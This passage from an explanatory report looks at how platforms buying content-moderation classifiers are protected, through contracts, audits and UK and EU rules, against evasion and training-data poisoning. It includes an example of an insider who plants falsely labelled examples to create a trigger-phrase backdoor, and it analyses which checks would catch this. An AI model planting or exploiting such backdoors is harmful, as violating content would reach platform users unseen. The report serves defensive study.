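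| Rescanning | Supply a clean classifier and enough capacity | Keep past posts and verdicts, then act on the new ones |

A buyer's evasion tests should use its own content because a vendor's standard tests may not include it. Microsoft's note lists only eight languages for Azure AI Content Safety, and a community may use coded words that no vendor has seen. The buyer should get permission before running large-scale tests because OpenAI and Microsoft both prohibit reverse engineering, and it's unclear whether they would object to a systematic search for triggers.

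The usual process for reporting errors may also be poorly suited to backdoors. Microsoft asks customers who find a missed violation to confirm it, try other severity settings, and consider a blocklist or a custom category before sending the details to its support team. These steps make sense for ordinary errors, but a blocklist could stop the posts that led to the complaint while leaving a backdoor in the classifier, and the vendor and its other customers might never hear about it. A buyer that finds several missed violations containing the same odd phrase should report them together and immediately.

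Rescanning old posts can require far more capacity than everyday moderation. OpenAI limits how fast customers can use its free model. If the limit were 1,000 posts a minute, the platform in the earlier example would need about 3.4 years to recheck the 1.8 billion posts it received while the backdoor was active. To finish sooner, it would have to arrange extra capacity with the vendor or use a different classifier.

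### Clauses that could close the gaps

In a data-origin warranty, the vendor would promise that it knows who supplied and labelled the training data, that a second person approved each change, and that nobody altered the data after approval. This is better than a promise that the classifier contains no backdoor, because an auditor can check whether the vendor followed a procedure, but no vendor can currently prove that a backdoor is absent. The vendor could still keep all these promises and train on clean-label poison, or on false labels that the second person missed.

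Such a warranty is worth little without a right to audit. OpenAI already gives customers a copy of an independent auditor's report on its security controls, once a year on request. If the auditor also examined how the company protects its moderation data, all its customers could use the same report. That would be much cheaper than separate audits, and fewer people would see training data that may include private messages or images of abuse.

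Buyers seeking a stronger right could adapt a clause in Microsoft's agreement that lets the vendor audit its customers. With 30 days' notice, Microsoft can send an independent auditor, bound by a confidentiality agreement, to check that a customer has paid for all the software it uses. The customer pays for the audit if unlicensed use is 5% or more of the total, and Microsoft pays otherwise. In the buyer's version, an auditor would check how the vendor protects the training data, and the vendor would pay if the auditor found serious failures.

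Vendors could give notice of changes with little effort. A contract could require a dated name for each version, notice before any update, and a period when both the old and new versions are available. OpenAI gives its moderation model a dated name, so a buyer can record which version it tested, but its contract requires notice only of updates that materially reduce functionality. An update that improved average accuracy but halved recall for Portuguese insults might not require notice. A notice clause should let a vendor fix an urgent weakness first and explain afterwards, because waiting out the notice period would give attackers extra time.

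An incident deadline would require the vendor to tell customers within a fixed time of discovering that a classifier was compromised. In the earlier example, a backdoor let 200 violations a day onto the platform. About 6,000 more would get through if the vendor waited 30 days to tell customers, compared with 600 if it waited three. The notice should be confidential at first, to keep the trigger from other attackers. The contract should also let the buyer stop using the classifier at once without paying for the rest of the term. OpenAI's existing terms let a customer terminate after a harmful update, but that right is poorly suited to a compromised classifier because the customer has only five business days to use it and must then give 30 days' notice.

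A higher cap for security failures would give the vendor a stronger reason to protect its training data. A cap of five years' fees, £1 million in the example, would cover only 2% of a £50 million penalty but all of a smaller one, such as the £730,000 fine. The clause would have to distinguish poisoning from evasion, which can be hard after an attack because flip tokens can look like planted triggers. The contract could therefore require the vendor to keep old versions of the classifier and its training records for investigators.

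A buyer could ask for test results on evasion instead of a guarantee against it. The vendor would run an agreed set of attacks on each new version and report the recall for each kind of alteration and the rate of wrongful flags. The set needs variety, since Hackett and colleagues found detectors that resisted one kind of attack and failed badly against another. It should also include private tests written by the buyer, so that the vendor can't train for them.

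How often buyers obtain any of these clauses isn't publicly known. Large customers can negotiate the standard terms, and Hive's *Terms of Use* allow for additional terms on particular services, but the results usually stay private. Microsoft's agreement treats its own terms as confidential, and OpenAI's forbids either side from making public statements about the contract without written permission. Some public bodies do publish their contracts, though, and a copy of Microsoft's agreement is available on a UK government website.

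A small forum that pays nothing has no realistic chance of negotiating better terms. If it could get one concession, notice of changes and incidents would probably help it more than a higher liability cap, because it could act on a notice without proving in a legal dispute that the vendor was at fault.

### Who answers for a free open-weight model?

When an open-weight moderation model fails, the platform that deploys it usually bears the loss. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence, and Meta publishes Llama Guard under its own licence. Both licences provide the model "as is" and exclude the publisher's liability as far as the law allows. Apache 2.0 gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of where the law may not allow this. A publisher that knowingly released a backdoored model could therefore still face a claim, but a platform would find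 it hard to win one over an ordinary missed violation.

Other companies may take on part of the responsibility. A cloud provider that hosts the model is responsible for its hosting under its own contract. A company that builds the model into a paid moderation product must keep its promises to its customers, even though the publisher promised it nothing. Apache 2.0 allows such a company to sell a warranty, but only on its own behalf.

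A platform that runs an open-weight model controls the model itself instead of relying on a vendor's contract. It can keep a tested version for as long as it likes, so its users wouldn't face a closure like Perspective's. It can also search the weights for triggers and rescan old posts as fast as its own computers allow. But attackers can download the same model and look for weaknesses in private, and checking the file against the publisher's hash wouldn't reveal poisoning that happened before the release.

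The publisher may also have no way to contact everyone who uses its model. If Meta found a backdoor in Llama Guard, it could post a warning and release a replacement, but it couldn't update the copies running on other companies' computers. Each platform needs someone who watches for such warnings and has the authority to disable the classifier.

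## What do regulators require of platforms and of the tools they buy?

A platform that buys its moderation classifier stays legally responsible for moderation in the UK and the EU. Under EU law, most platforms must publish accuracy figures for their automated systems, and the UK has set standards for tools that detect terrorist and child-abuse content. Few of these rules deal with poisoned training data, and the ones that do are voluntary or probably don't apply to moderation classifiers.

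### Can a platform pass its duty to a vendor?

The UK's Online Safety Act places its duties on the provider of a service, which for a social network is the organisation that controls who can use it. A vendor that only scores posts doesn't control access, so the duties stay with the network. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also places its obligations on the provider, and no clause in it lets a platform transfer them to a supplier. A contract can settle which company bears a loss, but the regulator can still fine the platform.

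Suppose a user of the gardening forum reports an advert for an illegal pesticide, and the vendor's classifier wrongly clears it. The DSA requires the forum to handle the report diligently and to tell the user if software made the decision. Unless the forum is a small business, qualified staff must also supervise its decisions on complaints, so it can't leave those entirely to the vendor's software.

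Ofcom, the UK regulator, can demand information from anyone who appears to hold it, which could include the vendor that trained a platform's classifier. This power is more useful for investigating a known failure than for finding one that nobody has noticed.

The two laws differ on whether a platform needs detection software. The DSA prohibits general monitoring obligations, while the UK Act's preventative duties envisage them, as Graham Smith (2025) points out in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, a post on his legal blog, Cyberleagle. EU rules therefore mostly govern how a platform uses the software it has chosen, but Ofcom can also recommend a kind of software or, in some cases, order a platform to use a particular product.

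### What the DSA makes platforms report

Article 15 of the DSA requires every platform, except those run by small businesses, to publish a report on its moderation at least once a year. If the platform uses automated tools, the report must explain their purpose, give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and describe any safeguards. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. The breakdown could show, for example, that a classifier is much less accurate in Hungarian than in English.

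The Act doesn't specify whether the error rate should cover wrongful removals, missed violations or both. In the earlier example, a platform's classifier removes 9,500 violations and 10,000 permitted posts a day. If users win 500 appeals, the platform could report that appeals overturned 2.6% of its automated removals, even though more than half of those removals were wrong. The figure would also leave out the 500 violations that stayed up, and it would still be 2.6% if a backdoor let through another 190 a day.

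The largest platforms also have to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor has a right of access to the platform's data and premises, can test its algorithms, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor could draw a fresh sample of posts to check the published accuracy figures. But the DSA sets no minimum recall, so a platform can meet its reporting duty with accurate figures for a poor classifier. The law also doesn't require auditors to look for tampering in a vendor's model, and in practice their access to the vendor's training records may depend on the vendor's contract with the platform.

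Audits also cover the largest platforms' yearly risk assessments. The assessments must consider how moderation systems affect risks such as the spread of illegal content, and whether people are deliberately manipulating the service. Evasion clearly falls within this duty, and the European Commission's preliminary case against Meta partly concerns scammers' repeated tactics. The DSA doesn't mention poisoned training data, but a careful platform might also assess that risk.

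### How Ofcom scores a detection tool

Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice ordering a platform to use a particular detection tool. A notice can cover terrorist content shared publicly, and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content shared publicly or privately. Ofcom, or an organisation it appoints, must first accredit the tool against minimum standards of accuracy.

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) advised the government in May on minimum accuracy standards for these tools and included a draft. The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September. By mid-November, Ofcom hadn't announced that any tool had passed, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026).

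Under the draft, accreditation only makes a tool eligible for a notice and is not an endorsement, so a platform choosing its own classifier can still pick an unaccredited one.

An assessor scores the developer's evidence under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability, which is the ability to keep the tool accurate as it and the threats change. Each principle has several objectives, and each objective has one or more questions. An answer earns 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 if the required evidence is missing or appears misleading. The score for an objective is

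100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions)

A tool must score at least 80 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on every other objective and 60 on each principle. It also needs an overall score of at least 60, with maintainability weighted at 10% and the other three principles at 30% each. The overall requirement is redundant, because a tool that scores at least 60 on every principle will also average at least 60.

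Some of the pass marks are demanding because an answer can't score between 1 point and 5. Ofcom lists five illustrative questions on performance metrics, worth 25 points in total. A developer needs 20 points to reach the 80% pass mark, which means full marks on at least four of the five questions.

The draft grades the developer's evidence and sets no minimum recall or maximum error rate, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that a tool catches 80% of violations. A thoroughly tested tool with modest recall could score higher than a more accurate one whose developer kept poor records.

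The false positive rate, the share of permitted content that a tool wrongly flags, is the only metric every developer must report. Ofcom has good reason to care about it, since even a low rate means many wrongful flags when violations are rare. But a tool that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero, so the rate is of little use without a measure of missed violations.

Ofcom lists the false negative rate, the share of violations missed, among other relevant metrics, alongside accuracy and processing speed. A developer must include the false positive rate, but whether it must include the false negative rate depends on what the assessor considers relevant. Full marks require analysis of all the relevant metrics, which should normally include misses. The developer must also show that the tool can detect the target content, and another question covers situations in which misses are more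 common.

### Data, components and updates

Several of the illustrative questions are about parts of a tool that its developer may have obtained from someone else or may change after accreditation.

| Subject | What full marks require |
|---|---|
| Labels and outside data sets | Several checks by a diverse group of moderators, and processes to protect the integrity of data from outside |
| Third-party components | Comprehensive risk assessments and suitable measures to manage the risks |
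| Sensitive actions | Suitable policies requiring approval by more than one person |
| Updates | Rigorous tests before each update and records of performance across versions |

Developers would also name any existing model they had adapted and list the other software their tool relies on in the application form. If Ofcom had accredited an earlier version, they would summarise the significant changes since then. An assessor could then see, for instance, that a new version has a different base model and ask for fresh evidence about it.

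Some developers can't inspect their training data. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal to hold, so an organisation with legal authority may keep them and let a developer train a tool without seeing them. The developer should then ask that organisation for the information about the data that it can't gather itself, or at least a summary.

If a developer has a valid reason for having no evidence, Ofcom can leave some questions out of the score, including those on bias and on how people labelled the data. This avoids excluding useful tools because of a law that their developers have to obey. But it can leave the assessor with little evidence about the data in which the developer would find it hardest to spot a false label.

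### Why Ofcom preferred an audit to its own tests

Ofcom also considered independent testing of tools but rejected making it mandatory, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Ofcom or another assessor would have run every tool of the same kind on the same data, so buyers could have compared the results directly and developers couldn't have chosen favourable test sets.

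Suitable test data is hard to get. The assessor would need a lawful source of illegal material and would have to keep it up to date. Ofcom also discussed how to reduce the risk that developers had already used the test data to build their tools, which would make the results look too good. Since most uploads are harmless, a realistic collection would have to be mostly harmless too. If one post in 1,000 were a violation, a test with 3,000 violations would need 3 million posts.

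Auditors can accept different evidence for different tools. Ofcom says in its consultation response that it chose broad principles so that the same standards could cover terrorism and child abuse, although recognising terrorist content can require more judgement about context. Ofcom wants developers to show that they have taken steps to assure a tool's accuracy before it considers requiring anyone to use it.

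The National Crime Agency, which investigates child abuse in the UK, argued that testing tools on the same data, including real abuse images, could help build trust. It also wanted an explicit ratio of illegal to harmless material. Ofcom agreed that the composition of test data matters but didn't adopt a fixed ratio. Videntifier, which makes matching software, suggested that makers of hash-matching tools report results on named industry databases or a standard test set. The advice requires neither, so two developers can submit figures that aren't comparable.

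The audit requires some outside testing. A developer needs independent verification of the tool to get full marks on overall performance, and independent evaluations to get full marks on handling unusual cases. Developers need full marks on four of the five performance questions, so they must meet at least one of these requirements. But the illustrative questions don't specify who chooses the evaluator, so it could be the vendor.

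X wanted continuing evaluation on its own platform instead of on hypothetical services. Ofcom replied that when it accredits a tool, it won't know which service might use it, and that it can consider testing compatibility before issuing a notice. This division of work makes sense, but it means a tool can be accredited without anyone having tested it on the language and images of the platform that later has to use it.

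Cyacomb, which makes detection software, questioned whether Ofcom should accredit individual products and suggested that the Act might allow it to accredit hash matching in general. Ofcom disagreed, partly because general accreditation could defeat the purpose of checking what each developer had done. The research on image fingerprints supports Ofcom's approach, since PDQ and PhotoDNA performed differently when tested on cropped pictures and under attack.

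Updates complicate accreditation. Cyacomb asked which changes would take a product outside its original accreditation. Vendors might be slow to fix a known weakness if every small change required a new audit. But if they could make any change without one, a product's accreditation would be little guide to the version a platform was running.

### Evasion tests, but no mention of backdoors

The illustrative questions cover deliberate attacks. One is about how the tool handles evasion, injection and altered inputs, and calls for documented simulation results. Another is about how the developer adapts the tool to new kinds of alteration. Developers also have to describe their plans for responding to large-scale manipulation and serious moderation failures.

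None of the questions mentions data poisoning or backdoors. The draft standards define an adversarial attack as manipulating input data to deceive a tool, which describes evasion of a finished tool. The question about the integrity of outside data sets is closer to poisoning, but false labels added by the developer's own staff would fall under the more general question of whether several people checked the labels.

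The scoring also allows weak evidence on attacks. The relevant objective has three illustrative questions worth 15 points in total, and a tool needs only 6 of those points to score 40. A developer could earn 5 points for general precautions against misuse, 1 for adapting to new alterations, and 0 for the question about attack simulations. The tool could still reach 60 for robustness with good answers to the other 17 questions under that principle, which cover topics such as secure development, recovery from failures and performance on different devices.

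Ofcom may change the questions before it runs the scheme. It could close this gap by setting a separate pass mark for the attack simulations and adding a question about who can alter training examples and labels.

### The separate rules on proactive technology

Accreditation is separate from Ofcom's codes of practice, which recommend measures that platforms can take to meet their duties. A code can recommend a kind of technology, such as hash matching, without naming an accredited product. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) describes the latest measures as rules, but a platform can in principle meet its duties in other ways.

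In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that some larger platforms should look for technology to detect fraud and other illegal behaviour, judge it against Ofcom's criteria, and use it if suitable. Under the narrower final version, large platforms should use software to find previously unknown images of child sexual abuse, but only in content that users share publicly. Martin reports that Ofcom dropped the fraud measure for now because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child-abuse images.

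The government put the new measures before Parliament on 16 November 2026. They amend four existing codes and add one on proactive technologies, which DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) labels "unknown content". The amendments recommend hash matching for known abuse images on pornography services and for illegal terrorist material. In May, Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) separately recommended hash matching for intimate images shared without consent.

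Neither the new code nor the amendments are in force yet. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Martin expects them to take effect in February 2027. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending proactive technology to other harms, so the fraud measure could return.

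More automated detection will give attackers more reason to evade or poison the tools. Ofcom's caution about fraud may lead platforms to miss scams that software could have caught, but it also means they won't have to rely on tools in which the regulator lacks confidence.

### Which AI security rules apply?

The EU's AI Act deals with poisoning much more directly. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take suitable measures against attacks on training data, pretrained components and the inputs to a finished system. Article 25 requires suppliers of components for these systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the developer. A vendor that built a high-risk classifier on someone else's model could use this requirement to ask how the model was made.

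Ordinary moderation classifiers are probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, which lists uses such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and border control, but not content moderation. The same software could become high-risk if a vendor adapted it for another use, such as police work. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for the listed uses to as late as December 2027.

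The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models may apply to a classifier's base model instead. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them technical documentation, including information about where the training data came from. Many free, open-source models are exempt from this requirement. Developers of the most capable models also have to test them against attacks and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. These duties could help a vendor choose a safer base model, but they don't cover the examples the vendor later uses to turn it into a moderation classifier.

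The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and hardware sold in the EU to assess cybersecurity risks, take care when using other companies' components, and handle vulnerabilities after a sale. It could cover a moderation program that a platform buys and runs on its own computers. It usually wouldn't cover a purely hosted classifier or software published without any commercial purpose. It's less clear how the Act applies when a company publishes only a model's weights.

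ETSI, a European standards organisation, offers more specific guidance in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, first published in 2025. Developers who follow it consider data poisoning when they analyse threats, control access to their data and models, and keep an audit trail. They also record the sources of public training data and publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. Records like these could expose some kinds of tampering. The baseline is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

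NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which distinguishes evasion, data poisoning and model poisoning, is voluntary. It gives vendors and buyers a common vocabulary, so a contract could use its terms to specify which attacks a vendor has to test for. Ofcom's draft definition of an adversarial attack covers only some of the attacks in NIST's taxonomy.

| Rule | Does it bind anyone? | Whom it covers | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
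| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Mainly developers of systems for listed uses, which don't include moderation | Originally August 2026, with a delay proposed |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Developers of many base models | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Manufacturers of software and hardware sold in the EU | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for most other duties |
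| ETSI baseline | No | Developers and operators who choose to follow it | Available since April 2025 |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Anyone who finds it useful | Available since March 2025 |

### Would any of this have exposed an insider's backdoor?

Suppose a vendor sells software that detects terrorist propaganda. One of its employees adds 32 examples with false labels to a training set of 33,000, so that the classifier lets through violating content that contains a secret phrase. The vendor approves the data without noticing, and a large platform with users in the UK and the EU buys the tool.

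Ofcom's mandatory metric, the false positive rate, couldn't reveal this backdoor because it depends only on permitted content, and the backdoor affects only violations. The false negative rate and the attack simulations wouldn't reveal it either, unless the tests happened to include the secret phrase or something close to it.

A review of the labels has the best chance, because a random check of 5,000 examples from a set this small would almost certainly include at least one of the 32. But under the illustrative questions on data sets, the vendor could score 0 for label checks and still pass the audit if it did well enough on the other two.

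Approval by a second person might have stopped the employee. But Ofcom's examples of sensitive actions are granting administrator privileges and exporting sensitive data, so a vendor could get full marks for its approval policy without applying it to training labels. All these checks also apply only if the vendor seeks accreditation, and it can sell its software without doing so.

The platform's DSA report would probably look normal, since a rarely used trigger phrase barely changes overall accuracy. An auditor who compared the missed posts might notice the phrase, but the DSA doesn't specifically require that search.

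The AI Act's poisoning rule comes closest to covering the insider's attack, but it probably doesn't apply to this classifier. Even if it did, it would only require suitable measures, which might not work. A vendor that followed ETSI's baseline would have an audit trail that might show who added the examples.

Some of the duties become more useful once someone discovers the backdoor. If attackers were using it and the Cyber Resilience Act covered the software, the vendor would have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, and inform affected users. Ofcom could demand the vendor's records, and an accredited vendor should already have procedures for investigating a security breach. The platform would still have to find the violations it had missed and answer to its regulators for them.
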